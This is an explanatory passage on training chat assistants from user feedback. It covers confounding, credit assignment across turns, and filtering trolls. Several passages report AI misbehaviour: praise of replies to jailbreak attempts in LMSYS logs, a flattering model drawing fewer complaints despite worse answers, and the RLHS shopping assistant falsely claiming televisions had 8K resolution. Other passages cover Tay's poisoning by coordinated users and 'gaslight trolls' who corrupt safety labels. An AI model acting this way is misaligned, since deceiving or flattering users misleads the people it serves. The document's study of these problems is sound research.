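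Some pushback comes from how people work. Baumann and colleagues describe "vague requesters", who leave decisions to the agent, and "mind changers", who redirect the goal partway through. A developer who asks for a blue button and then decides on green may seem to be correcting the agent, even though it did what he asked. Mind changers account for 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of the other sessions.

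Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, applied a stricter test to 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from SWE-chat. They counted a breakdown only if the developer objected and quotations from the log supported the claim that the agent had departed from what the developer asked for or meant. In command-line sessions, they found about 0.05 breakdowns per user message. This can't be compared directly with the 45.7%, because one breakdown can lead to several complaints and the team excluded doubtful cases. Still, the ninefold gap suggests that much pushback is ordinary steering.

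The team also had GPT-5.4 label the causes of the 16,118 confirmed breakdowns. It attributed 36% to the agent failing to follow a clear instruction and 15% to an ambiguous or incomplete instruction, and it could not determine the cause of 27%. The remaining causes, such as acting before checking the project, also lay with the agent. An unclear instruction was involved in 44% of the cases where the agent had misread what the developer wanted. Tang and colleagues collected only breakdowns between developer and agent, so these shares leave out complaints about anything other than the agent's work.

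Users can also blame the wrong party. Martinez Montes and Khojah (2025) surveyed 62 software engineers in industry and universities for *Emotional Strain and Frustration in LLM Interactions in Software Engineering*. Those who felt angry mostly blamed the model, while those who felt disappointed, sad or guilty often blamed themselves for not writing the right prompt. *Cognitive Correlates of Emotional Dispositions* reports a similar pattern from an experiment with 244 people. In a scenario about achievement, angry participants tended to blame other people, while sad participants tended to blame themselves.

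Whom users blame affects what the log records. After an unexpected answer, 41 of the 62 engineers changed their prompt and 12 gave the model feedback. Engineers who blame themselves may quietly rewrite a prompt that was fine, while angry ones may scold the model for a question they asked badly. Anger in a message is therefore better evidence of whom the user blames than of who was at fault.

### Which requests draw praise and complaints?

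Liu and colleagues looked for causes in the requests. For both public logs, they compared about 1,000 requests whose replies had drawn complaints, 1,000 whose replies had drawn praise, and 1,000 chosen at random. Software scored each request for toxicity and on seven quality criteria, such as whether it was specific or called for creativity. The table shows the scores for two of these criteria and the average of all seven, on a scale from 0 to 1.

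| Log | Requests | Specificity | Creativity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Random | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Drew complaints | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Drew praise | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| WildChat | Random | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| WildChat | Drew complaints | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| WildChat | Drew praise | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.33 |

In LMSYS-Chat-1M, where people were mostly testing models, complaints tended to follow vaguer requests, so users' own prompts probably explain some of the complaints. WildChat does not show this pattern.

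In WildChat, the requests that drew praise had the highest average quality, but only because of their creativity scores. On the other six criteria, they averaged 0.30, compared with 0.33 for random requests. A model trained on praised replies would therefore learn disproportionately from creative requests.

Refusals explain few of the complaints. They made up about 2.5% of replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M and under 1% in WildChat, and the rates were similar for replies that drew complaints, replies that drew praise and random replies. The few complaints about justified refusals are still worth filtering out before training, as Peng and colleagues do.

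Liu and colleagues' evidence only partly supports their conclusion that most negative feedback results from unsatisfying answers. They ruled out refusals and, in WildChat, poor prompts, but they didn't check for complaints about the product, the task or the user's life. Their complaint detector was also often wrong, which would make real differences between the groups look smaller.

In both logs, the requests that drew praise scored slightly higher for toxicity than random ones. When the team read examples, they found users praising the model for answering inappropriate requests, sometimes to encourage it to go further. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of the praised requests were attempts to get around the model's safety rules. Because this praise is about the reply, a detector that identified the target of every message would not filter it out. The developer needs a separate check on whether the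 model should have answered at all.

### Moods that come from elsewhere

People's reactions to a reply can also reflect a mood that the reply did not cause. The best-known evidence comes from two experiments in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (Schwarz and Clore, 1983). In one, 61 students described a happy or sad event in detail, which put them in a matching mood, and then rated their lives as a whole. Those in a sad mood gave lower ratings, unless the experimenters had told them that the small soundproofed room made people feel tense and depressed. In the other, an interviewer phoned people on sunny or rainy days. People were less satisfied with their lives on rainy days, unless the interviewer first asked about the weather.

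*Mood as Information* (Schwarz and Clore, 2003) explains that people judge something partly by asking themselves how they feel about it, and can mistake an existing mood for a reaction to it. The effect disappears when they notice where the mood came from.

The weather result has not replicated well. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, cites an Australian survey with 90,000 observations and an American one with about a million people, neither of which found an effect of weather on life satisfaction. The original effect was also implausibly large. At 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, it exceeded the gap of about 1.5 points between people who married in the past year and people who were widowed. Simonsohn adds that this evidence doesn't refute the theory about mood, and Schwarz has objected that the large surveys never measured mood.

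A later experiment fits the theory better. O'Donnell, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Life satisfaction and happiness in patients shielding from the COVID-19 global pandemic*, phoned 200 kidney transplant patients who were isolating at home. Patients who were first asked how the pandemic was making them feel rated their life satisfaction one point higher out of ten, but they also said they felt happier at that moment. The theory predicts that people will discount a bad mood, not that the mood will lift, so the question may have raised their ratings by cheering them up.

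Online reviews are a closer parallel to conversation logs. In *Offline Context Affects Online Reviews*, Leif Brandes and Yaniv Dover matched hotel reviews to the weather where the guests lived. Guests wrote 6.5% more reviews on rainy days, and their ratings were 0.1 points lower. The data covered 3 million bookings and 340,000 reviews, according to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Bad weather changed both the reviews and the number of people who wrote them, so gloomy reviewers were over-represented. The effect on each rating was tiny, though, and is a more realistic guide to the effect of a passing mood than the 1.7 points from 1983.

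How much this applies to a chat with an assistant depends on the user's feeling and the assistant's reply. Schwarz and Clore distinguish moods, which have no particular object, from emotions such as anger, which are about something. A man who is furious with his landlord knows why he is angry, so the anger is less likely to affect his judgment of a soup recipe. It is more likely to do so once it has faded into general irritability. Mood should also matter less when the user can check the reply. A recipe that calls for three onions instead of one is wrong whatever the user's mood, while a long-winded or overfamiliar answer may be annoying only when the user is already in a bad mood.

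Users' moods make a comparison of two models noisier but don't bias it if they are unrelated to which model someone uses, as when the weather causes them. They bias the comparison when one model gets more of the conversations that people start in a bad mood, such as questions about debt or illness.

### When the better model draws more complaints

Task difficulty can bias a comparison in the same way, and much more strongly. Suppose a company runs two models and sends most of its hard requests to model A.

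| | Hard requests | Complaints | Easy requests | Complaints | All complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 4 (2%) | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) |
| Model B | 200 | 24 (12%) | 800 | 24 (3%) | 48 of 1,000 (4.8%) |

Model A draws fewer complaints on hard requests and fewer on easy ones, but more overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It arises because difficulty is a confounder: it affects both which model answers and how often people complain. If each model had received equal numbers of hard and easy requests, their complaint rates would have been

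$$\text{A: } \frac{10\%+2\%}{2}=6.0\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{B: } \frac{12\%+3\%}{2}=7.5\%.$$

A developer who looked only at the totals would retire the better model. This can happen without deliberate routing, because people tend to take their hardest problems to the model they think is stronger.

Tang and colleagues found 0.132 breakdowns per user message when developers worked with coding agents in a code editor and 0.051 when they worked from the command line. The team acknowledges that the agents and tasks also differed, so the command line isn't necessarily the better setting.

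### Separating the model from its circumstances

One remedy is to have both models answer the same requests, which removes differences in difficulty. But the user saw only one of the replies, so somebody else has to judge the other. Liu and colleagues did something similar when they had GPT-4o-mini write new replies to requests from the logs and used a reward model to compare these with the originals. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the new reply won 86% of the time when the original had drawn a complaint and 88% of the time for random requests. In WildChat, the figures were 90% and 88%. If the complaints had picked out especially bad replies, the new ones should have won clearly more often there, though the detector's errors may have hidden a difference. Without the random requests for comparison, the 86% would have looked like strong evidence against the original replies.

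Developers who want to keep users' real reactions can instead compare the models on similar requests, as the table does by separating hard from easy. This is less reliable when difficulty varies within a category. If model A also gets the hardest requests in the hard group, it can still look worse than B within that group. Matching also fails for any type of request that only one model receives.

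Random assignment avoids both problems. If chance decides which model answers each new conversation, difficulty, mood and login trouble will be about equally distributed between the models, as will factors nobody thought to measure. But this requires many conversations. With 1,000 per model, model B would still look better than A about 9% of the time by luck. Detecting the gap between 6.0% and 7.5% reliably takes about 4,400 per model. Complaints unrelated to the reply still add noise. If they appeared in another 3% of conversations with each model, the developer would need about 6,100 per model.

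Even then, the experiment measures how the models affect complaints, which isn't quite the same as their quality. A model that flatters its users could draw fewer complaints with worse answers. Random assignment also can't show whether the model caused any particular complaint, so it helps a company choose between models but doesn't remove the noise from individual training examples.

The developer can ask another model to judge what each apparent complaint is about. The judge has to be able to answer "nothing", since a message may contain no complaint. In the test by Saito and colleagues, for example, GPT-5.1 mistook a programmer's change of subject for dissatisfaction. Dissatisfied users do sometimes change the subject, though, so the judge can't ignore such messages.

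Tang and colleagues had to discard 13,778 of the 29,896 supposed breakdowns that GPT-5.4 first extracted. In some cases, it had flagged behaviour as wrong when the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction. In others, it had blamed the agent for a failure whose explanation was in files missing from the log. For confirmed breakdowns, GPT-5.4 identified the same cause as the researchers 72% of the time. The two researchers had agreed with each other in only 65% of cases before discussing them, so the difficulty comes partly from the logs and not just from the model.

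Throwing out the unclear cases creates a new selection bias. GPT-5.4 couldn't determine a cause for about half of the breakdowns involving faulty code, but it attributed nearly three quarters of those involving a broken instruction to the agent's failure to follow it. An agent trained only on complaints with a clear cause would get much more practice at following instructions than at writing code that works.

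## Which reply in a long conversation earned the reaction?

A complaint about the assistant's work may have little to do with the reply just before it. Suppose the man with the soup recipe cooks again the following week. The assistant gives him a good recipe, then answers a question about stock. In its third reply, it tells him to add two tablespoons of salt, when the soup needs two teaspoons. He asks what to serve with the soup, and the assistant suggests olives and feta. Then he tastes the soup and writes, "This is inedible." The developer's software scores the conversation −1, and the developer has to decide how much of that score to assign to each reply.

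In general, a conversation with $T$ replies has one overall score $R$, and the developer wants credits $r_1,\dots,r_T$ such that

$$r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T = R.$$

This is one equation with $T$ unknowns, so the developer can choose all but one of the credits freely and set the last to make the sum correct. For the soup, the credits could be 0, 0, 0 and −1, or 5, −5, −1 and 0.

A large log helps only if a single rule scores every reply. The usual rule is a reward model $r_\theta$, whose settings $\theta$ training adjusts to make this error as small as possible, averaged over all conversations:

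$$\left(R-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\right)^2.$$

Here $a_t$ is a reply and $s_t$ is everything that came before it. The credits in one conversation now constrain those in others, because similar replies must get similar credits. But a log contains far more replies than scores. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* that a model can match the totals with credits that are of little use for training. Choosing among the possible credits therefore requires another criterion.

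Even the sum is an assumption. It suits Ren and colleagues' examples, such as the distance a robot runs or the number of products a factory makes, but a user's opinion may not work that way. One wrong measure of salt ruined the soup, and no number of good replies would have made up for it.

### Splitting a score of −1

The table shows three ways to divide the score for the soup.

| Method | Reply 1 (recipe) | Reply 2 (stock) | Reply 3 (salt) | Reply 4 (olives) |
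|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the last reply | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Evenly | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Change in predicted score | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |

The first method assumes that people react to what they have just read. Here it would teach the assistant to stop suggesting olives and leave the salt alone.

Spreading a conversation's score evenly across its replies assumes nothing about where the problem was, and it works better than one might expect when a log contains many similar replies. Suppose each conversation has four replies, and half the conversations score +1 and half −1. A harmless type of reply that is equally common in both halves averages 0, while a mistake that appears only in the bad half averages −0.25. But apologies also appear mostly in conversations where something has gone wrong, so they would average nearly −0.25 too, and the assistant would learn not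 to apologise.

The third row uses the method of Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, which they developed for games whose points arrive long after the moves that earned them. They train a model on finished games to predict the final score at every step, and credit each step with the change in the prediction:

$$r_t = g_t - g_{t-1}.$$

Suppose the predicted score for the soup conversation starts at 0 and stands at +0.2, +0.1, −0.7 and −1.0 after the four replies. The third reply gets most of the blame because the prediction fell by 0.8 after it, although the complaint followed the fourth. The credits sum to −1.0 because every prediction except the first and last cancels out. If the last prediction had been −0.9, the credits would sum to −0.9, and RUDDER would add the missing −0.1 as a separate correction at the end.

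The extra information comes from other conversations, from which the predictor has learned how recipes with too much salt turn out. A constant error in its predictions does little harm. If every prediction from the first reply onwards were 0.3 too low, only the first reply's credit would change. Errors that fluctuate are worse, because each fluctuation gives a reply credit or blame it didn't earn.

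Arjona-Medina and colleagues also describe a problem they call "explaining away". A late stage of a game can contain enough information to predict the score without looking at the moves that produced it. In the soup conversation, "This is inedible" would do that. A predictor could achieve a low overall error by waiting for angry messages, and its prediction would then stay near +0.1 after the salt. To prevent this, the researchers show the predictor only what changed between one step and the next. This suits a game whose screen displays the results of everything so far, but a complaint is itself a change, so a developer would also have to hide the user's final reaction from the predictor.

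Predictions can also move because of something the user writes. Suppose the man had mentioned, before the third reply, that he had lost his measuring spoons, and the prediction had dropped from +0.1 to −0.2. The third reply would then account for only 0.5 of the fall, and the other 0.3 would not be credited to any reply. A developer can separate the two effects by predicting just before and just after each reply. The credits then no longer add up to $R$, which is reasonable, since the assistant doesn't cause everything that goes wrong in a conversation.

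RUDDER's results were mixed outside the simple tasks designed for it. On 52 Atari games, it learned faster than the standard method on 32 and finished with a higher average score on 29. The 29 is close to the 26 expected by chance, though the gains were larger in games with long delays.

Ren and colleagues returned to fitting the sum directly, which is expensive when a model has to score every step of a long sequence at once. Their randomized return decomposition scores a random sample of $K$ steps and multiplies the result by $T/K$ to estimate the total. Sampling has a useful side effect, because it adds this penalty to the error:

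$$T^2\cdot \operatorname{Var}(r)\cdot\frac{1}{K}\left(1-\frac{K-1}{T-1}\right).$$

$\operatorname{Var}(r)$ is the variance of the credits within the sequence. For the third row of the table it is 0.1325, so with samples of two replies the penalty is about 0.71. An even split has no penalty. The method therefore favours even credits and assigns uneven ones only where enough data support them. With $K=1$ it reduces to even spreading, and with $K=T$ the penalty disappears.

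The team tested this on simulated robots that learned to move over as many as 1,000 steps and received their total reward only at the end. With samples of 64 steps, the method generally beat both RUDDER and spreading the reward evenly across steps, and it did worse in most tasks when the team removed the penalty. The test involved no people, and each robot's total reward was the sum of its rewards at each step.

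### Ratings and smiles

*Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation with Local Implicit* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) tests these methods on conversation. It uses recordings of 1,656 video calls between people, averaging 31 minutes, after which participants rated how positive they had felt. An average call has 159 turns, so each participant's single rating measures the combined effect of about 80 turns by the other person.

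The decomposition methods did poorly on this data. Always guessing the average rating gave a squared error of 245. RUDDER's credits gave 286, and even spreading gave 394, although it isn't designed to reproduce the total. Randomized decomposition lowered the error to 172, but it gave nearly every remark the same credit.

Lee and colleagues therefore also used software to judge, for each remark, whether the listener's face looked positive. They trained a reward model both to match the overall rating and to give higher scores to remarks that drew a positive expression, a combination they call GELI. They used the reward model to train Meta's LLaMA-2, and 300 crowd workers compared the replies.

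| Signal used in training | Replies rated positive | Would talk to this model again |
|---|---|---|
| None (original LLaMA-2) | 26.7% | 28.0% |
| Overall rating only | 16.3% | 11.3% |
| Facial expressions only | 25.3% | 26.0% |
| Both | 44.3% | 41.7% |

Training on the overall rating alone made the model worse. Combining the rating with listeners' facial expressions helped, although the team trained each version only once and the positivity figure varied widely between groups of test conversations. The listeners were also reacting to other people, and a typed chat has no facial expressions to use.

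A follow-up, *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback via Large Language Model Multimodal Reward* (2025), replaced the decomposition with a request to OpenAI's o3-mini. The prompt contained the transcript and the rating, with instructions to divide the rating among one speaker's remarks so that the credits added up to it. The squared error fell to about 25, which is less impressive than it looks because the model already had the total its credits were supposed to match.

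A better check is whether remarks that drew a positive expression got more credit. When the prompt contained only the transcript, the resulting reward model scored these remarks no higher than others (a difference of −0.001). When the prompt also described the listener's face, gaze and voice, the difference was 0.012, compared with 0.063 for GELI, which was trained directly on the expressions. In one call, a speaker asked, "have you finished college?" o3-mini gave the question neutral or slightly positive credit from the words alone, but clearly negative credit when it also had the listener's reactions.

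In the human evaluation, the o3-mini version with these descriptions did about as well as GELI, and it doesn't require researchers to design a formula for reading faces. But small changes in the wording of the prompt could considerably change how much credit each reply gets.

### The user's next message

Text conversations have their own cue, the user's next message. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, August 2026) used it to train customer-service agents that talk to customers and operate software. Its method, feedback-aware credit assignment, applies each reaction to everything the agent did since the customer's previous message.

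A language model simulated each customer and labeled what the customer was doing in each message. The agent couldn't see these labels. Confirming something, closing the conversation or supplying requested information counted as +1. Asking for clarification, challenging a solution or changing one's mind counted as −1, and vague messages counted as 0. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a customer's change of mind may have nothing to do with the agent.

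The agent attempts each task several times, and the method compares reactions at the same point in each attempt. Suppose the second customer reaction is +1 in three of four attempts and −1 in the other. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.87, so the standardised scores are +0.58 three times and −1.73 once. The method halves these scores and adds them to a score for whether the whole attempt succeeded, which the system checks in its database. If all four attempts draw the same reaction, it adds nothing to the score.

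The baseline was training on the final outcome alone. The table shows the percentage of tasks that two sizes of Qwen3 completed, averaged over three training runs and grouped by task type.

| Test tasks | 8B, outcome only | 8B, with reactions | 14B, outcome only | 14B, with reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone support (2 sets) | 30.3 | 47.4 | 38.5 | 83.2 |
| Airlines, shops and banking (7 sets) | 35.9 | 38.6 | 43.7 | 44.0 |
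| All nine sets | 34.7 | 40.6 | 42.5 | 52.7 |

Nearly all of the larger model's 10.2-point gain came from phone support, although the agents had not practised on it with either method. Phone support customers carry out steps on their own phones and report what happened, so their next message often shows whether the agent's instruction worked. When an airline agent changes a booking in a database, the customer can't see whether it changed the right field and may say thank you either way.

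Further tests on the smaller model show how much depends on linking a reaction to the right stretch of work. In a single training run, the aligned version completed 39.4% of tasks, compared with 34.7% for outcome-only training. When the team shifted every reaction by one customer message, so that the wrong stretch got the credit, the rate fell to 33.9%, which erased the gain. When they instead randomised which reactions were positive and negative, it fell to 32.7%.

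But the method never passes a later reaction back to earlier replies. In the soup conversation, "This is inedible" would count only against the olives, and the salt would get an equal share of the penalty for the overall failure. The method would also be harder to use on a real log, where users don't label their own messages and detectors often misread them.

### Credit for what happens later

Some replies do their good or harm several turns later, especially in conversations about personal difficulties. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, trained models to give emotional support, again with simulated users. One language model played a person in distress, and another judged how each reply changed that person's needs for understanding, for emotional comfort and for practical initiative. If $x$, $y$ and $z$ are the unmet needs, the distance still to go is

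$$\phi_t=\sqrt{x_t^2+y_t^2+z_t^2}, \qquad r_t=\phi_{t-1}-\phi_t.$$

A reply that moves the person from (3, 4, 0) to (3, 0, 0) shortens the distance from 5 to 3 and earns a credit of 2. As in RUDDER, the credits add up to the total change, but they are based on the judge's estimate of the person's current state, while RUDDER uses a forecast of the final score.

MICA then adds a second credit that includes later progress, with each later turn counting 5% less than the one before. Suppose a painful but necessary question sets the person back by 1, and the next two replies each gain 2. The question's longer-term credit is −1 + 0.95 × 2 + 0.95² × 2 ≈ 2.7, so the assistant can learn to ask it. But a mistake also earns credit for the repairs that follow it. Comparing the credit with that of other conversations at the same turn only partly corrects for this.

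The table shows scores on EMPA, the benchmark from which the team built its training environment. All the trained versions learned from the same judge's scores but differed in how they credited those scores to replies.

| Credit | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.7 | 68.9 |
| One total per conversation | 28.2 | 73.6 |
| Immediate progress for each reply | 50.3 | 78.3 |
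| Immediate and later progress (MICA) | 58.2 | 84.2 |

For the smaller model, most of the improvement came from crediting each reply separately, and later progress added less. On EQ-Bench, a separate test of emotional understanding, MICA raised the two models' scores by only 1.3 and 1.7 points. Replacing the judge with either of two other models changed the final EMPA scores by less than three points. These results don't show that people in distress would feel better supported. An assistant talking to a real person would also have to estimate $x$, $y$ and $z$ from the person's words alone.

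### Marking the mistake directly

The problem is worse for coding agents, because a session can include hundreds of actions. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, which describes Cursor's May 2026 coding model, calls a reward for a whole session "a noisy signal for where it went wrong". Its example is an agent that tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, gets the error "Tool not found" and carries on. One such error among hundreds of valid actions hardly affects the final reward.

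Cursor's method, targeted textual feedback, inserts a short hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the message where the model made the mistake. The hint makes the model less likely to choose the unavailable tool and more likely to choose a valid one. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards its probabilities with it, for that message only, while the reward for the whole session still applies. For example, if the model picked the unavailable tool 60% of the time without the hint and 2% with it, training would push the 60% towards 2%.

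The hint shows both where the mistake is and which way to correct it, which dividing a score cannot do. But someone must already know which message was wrong. That is easy when the software reports an error, and much harder when the agent misunderstood the project an hour earlier. Cursor writes the hints itself, separately from the live customer reactions it also trains on. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the reinforcement learning ran in a simulated copy of the company's coding tools. The company's post gives no figures for how much the hints helped.

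### When the error surfaces later

Users sometimes point out an error many replies after the assistant made it. Suppose an assistant draws up a household budget in its second reply and leaves out the rent. Replies three to nine repeat the wrong total, and then the user writes, "You need to add the rent." People usually correct the latest version, so the message seems to be about the ninth reply. Training on the message as feedback on that reply is still useful, since the assistant could have caught the error there, but it teaches the assistant to repair budgets more than to draw them up properly.

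Passing the penalty backwards doesn't locate the error either. With MICA's 5% discount per reply, the second reply would receive about 70% of the penalty (0.95⁷), but the eighth, which only repeated the total, would receive 95%. A return predictor could do better if it had seen enough budgets without rent. A language model that reads the whole conversation could also do better by looking for the first reply that should have included the rent, provided it recognises the omission.

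Other errors surface only after the conversation has ended and the user's reaction has been logged. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this with a shopping assistant. They trained one version on feedback given right after the conversation and another on feedback given after the evaluator had seen how the purchase turned out. In both cases, a language model played the evaluator and simulated the outcomes.

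They then tested the two versions on 200 real people, who had requirements such as 8K resolution for a television and had to ask the assistant about the products. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again.

| Version trained on | Rating at once | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
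|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Feedback after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

At the end of the conversation, users were about equally happy with both versions of the assistant, and the better version's advantage appeared only when buyers learned the truth about the product. In one example, the version trained on immediate feedback falsely said that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the other correctly said that none did. The first rating was therefore a poor guide to which assistant had helped, and any method of dividing it among the replies would give positive credit to some of the false claims.

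If a model simulates the outcome, the developer doesn't have to wait for it. In the recipe example, the model would describe how the soup tastes with two tablespoons of salt before anyone judged the recipe. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation don't give the assistant an incentive to mislead, as long as the simulation doesn't depend on what the assistant told the user. But the simulation can't expose a mistake that the simulating model would also make. It is harder to predict whether a piece of career advice will look wise in a year than to check a television against its specification.

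Alternatively, the developer can ask the user later, or watch for a new conversation in which the same person returns to the problem. The developer then has to link the two conversations and find the faulty reply in the first. By then the assistant may have changed. At Cursor's fastest pace of one new version every five hours, a fault that surfaced after three days would come from a model about 14 versions old.

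## What do trolls and strategic users do to the data?

Every method of assigning credit assumes that users mean what they say. In March 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter to learn from the people who talked to it. Within a day it had denied the Holocaust and insulted a female game developer (Fortune, 2016). Microsoft took Tay offline and blamed a coordinated attack by some users.

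Tay's attackers wanted to do harm, but feedback can mislead for other reasons too, and different kinds of users leave different traces in the data. A careless user reacts without paying attention. A troll gives deliberately false or harmful feedback. A strategic user has a sincere preference and exaggerates it to move the model further toward it. A coordinated group agrees to react the same way, out of malice or for a cause its members believe in.

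| Source | What they might do to the soup assistant | Trace in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Careless user | Presses thumbs down by mistake | Random errors |
| Troll | Calls correct amounts wrong and praises wrong ones | Consistently wrong labels |
| Strategic user | Finds the replies a little long and rejects every long one as useless | Exaggerated intensity |
| Coordinated group | Sends hundreds of complaints about one recipe in an evening | A burst of similar feedback |

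Consistently wrong labels do more damage than random ones. Suppose honest users approve of a good reply 90% of the time and of a bad one 10% of the time, a gap of 80 points. If half of all users press buttons at random, the approval rates become 70% and 30%, and the gap shrinks to 40 points. If half are trolls who always reverse their opinion, both rates become 50% and the gap disappears.

### Filtering labels or filtering people

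Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta (2022) tested ways of removing trolls from training data in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They took 200 messages that crowdworkers had labelled safe or unsafe and divided them among simulated users, about ten messages each. Half of the users were helpers, who kept the correct labels, and half were trolls, who flipped 80% of theirs, so about 40% of all labels were wrong. They then trained a classifier on these labels to recognise unsafe messages.

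To find suspicious labels, the team trained a model on part of the data and compared its predictions with the users' labels on the rest. One filter dropped every label that disagreed with the prediction. Another dropped all of a user's labels if too many of them disagreed. A softer version gave each label a score that combined the two:

$$\text{score} = \alpha f + (1-\alpha)\, g.$$

Here $f$ is the probability that the model assigns to the user's label, $g$ is the average of that probability over the same user's other labels, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Suppose a user labels a message unsafe, the model assigns that label a probability of 0.3, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. If $g$ is 0.9, the label scores 0.60. If $g$ is 0.25, it scores 0.275. With a cut-off of 0.5, the filter keeps the label from the more trustworthy user and drops the same label from the other.

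The table shows the classifier's error rate on a separate set of 1,000 correctly labelled messages.

| Method | All users are helpers | Half the users are trolls |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 5% | 19% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% |
| Soft per-user weighting | 4% | 15% |
| Remove suspicious users, then suspicious labels from the rest | 5% | 12% |
| Remove exactly the troll data | 4% | 8% |

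In Ju and colleagues' results, the gains came from using a person's record to help judge each label. Removing whole users did worse than removing single labels, because it discarded the correct labels that part-time trolls also supplied and kept the wrong labels of trolls it missed. These results support a narrower conclusion than the one Ju and colleagues draw, which is that user-based methods work best because trolls tend to be repeat offenders.

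Every filter failed against what the team calls a "gaslight troll", who submits only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise and marks them all as safe. Removing suspicious users raised the error rate from 21% with no filter to 38%. The training data contained no correctly labelled messages of this difficult kind, so the model had little basis for detecting the trolls' false labels. Someone who praises an assistant only when it complies with subtly harmful requests would present a similar problem.

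### What BlenderBot 3's users did

Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022, which gave it a real source of mixed feedback. In a first check, Ju and colleagues used 527 messages that people had sent to the chatbot and that crowdworkers had judged good or bad. Soft per-user weighting identified the bad messages better than looking at each message alone. But the check covered rude or nonsensical messages, not false ratings, so it shows only that bad behaviour tends to recur in the same people.

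Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, had crowdworkers check users' ratings. The crowdworkers agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes. Three of them judged each reply, and one dislike was enough to count the reply as disliked. If each one independently approved of 89% of the liked replies, all three would approve of only about 70%, so the disagreement doesn't mean that three likes in ten were dishonest.

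In a larger analysis, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) found that people who misbehave in conversation often rate honestly. They classed a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, and as ordinary otherwise. About 30% of users had adversarial conversations. The table shows how often crowdworkers judged the chatbot's replies to be good.

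| Replies that users... | Ordinary conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Liked | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Did not rate | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Marked as off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |

A like was weaker evidence of a good reply in adversarial conversations, where the share of good replies was 4 points higher with a like, compared with 7 points in other conversations. Complaints that a reply was off topic were about equally reliable in both. A developer who threw out all feedback from rude users would lose many accurate complaints.

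Removing suspicious users from the real ratings also helped less than in the simulation. A reward model trained on 94,428 thumbs ratings judged new replies correctly 80.7% of the time, and 82.0% after Xu and colleagues dropped people who often disagreed with its predictions. A model trained on about 23,000 crowdworker labels reached 88.8%. The test favoured the crowdworkers, because it counted their unanimous judgments as correct. Still, trolls that this filter can catch explain only a small part of the gap. Honest differences of opinion and careless clicks probably explain more. (Later chapters of the BlenderBot story, in which Meta trained new chatbots on these reactions, are a separate matter.)

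### Estimating how reliable each rater is

A developer can estimate how often each rater is right and adjust for it, instead of removing unreliable raters. Suppose raters A, B and C judge five replies. A makes one mistake, B is always right, and C always says the opposite of the truth.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Reply 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Good | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
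| Rater A | Good | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Rater B | Good | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Rater C | Bad | Bad | Bad | Good | Good |
| Majority | Good | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

The majority is wrong about reply 3 because A made a mistake and C inverted their vote. The developer doesn't know the truth, so they first compare each rater with the majority. A agrees five times out of five, B four times and C once. To turn these counts into odds of being right, the developer adds one to each rater's agreements and disagreements, which keeps the odds from becoming infinite. A's odds are 6 to 1, B's are 2.5 to 1 and C's are 0.4 to 1.

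The developer then weighs the votes again. B's "good" multiplies the odds that reply 3 is good by 2.5. A's "bad" divides them by 6. C's "bad" divides them by 0.4, which is the same as multiplying by 2.5:

$$\frac{2.5}{6\times 0.4}\approx 1.04.$$

That is just enough to change reply 3 to "good". With the corrected labels, B is right five times, A four times and C never, so the odds become 6, 2.5 and 1/6. Weighing the votes once more gives

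$$\frac{6}{2.5\times \tfrac{1}{6}} = 14.4,$$

or a probability of about 94% that reply 3 is good. The labels no longer change, and the procedure stops.

C's false labels helped to find the right answer because a rater who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right. A rater who answers at random has odds of 1 to 1, so multiplying by those odds leaves the estimate unchanged. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) applied a method of this kind, latent class analysis, to simulated chatbot users. The method recovered the correct labels with high accuracy even when 90% of the users were trolls, provided the trolls flipped nearly all their labels. When that 90% answered at random instead, the method did badly, sometimes worse than a majority vote.

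The table would fit equally well if C were honest and the other two were mostly wrong, so someone has to decide which side to trust. The worked example assumes the initial majority is right. Ilagan instead assumed that most messages were safe, so the method could still work when most users were trolls.

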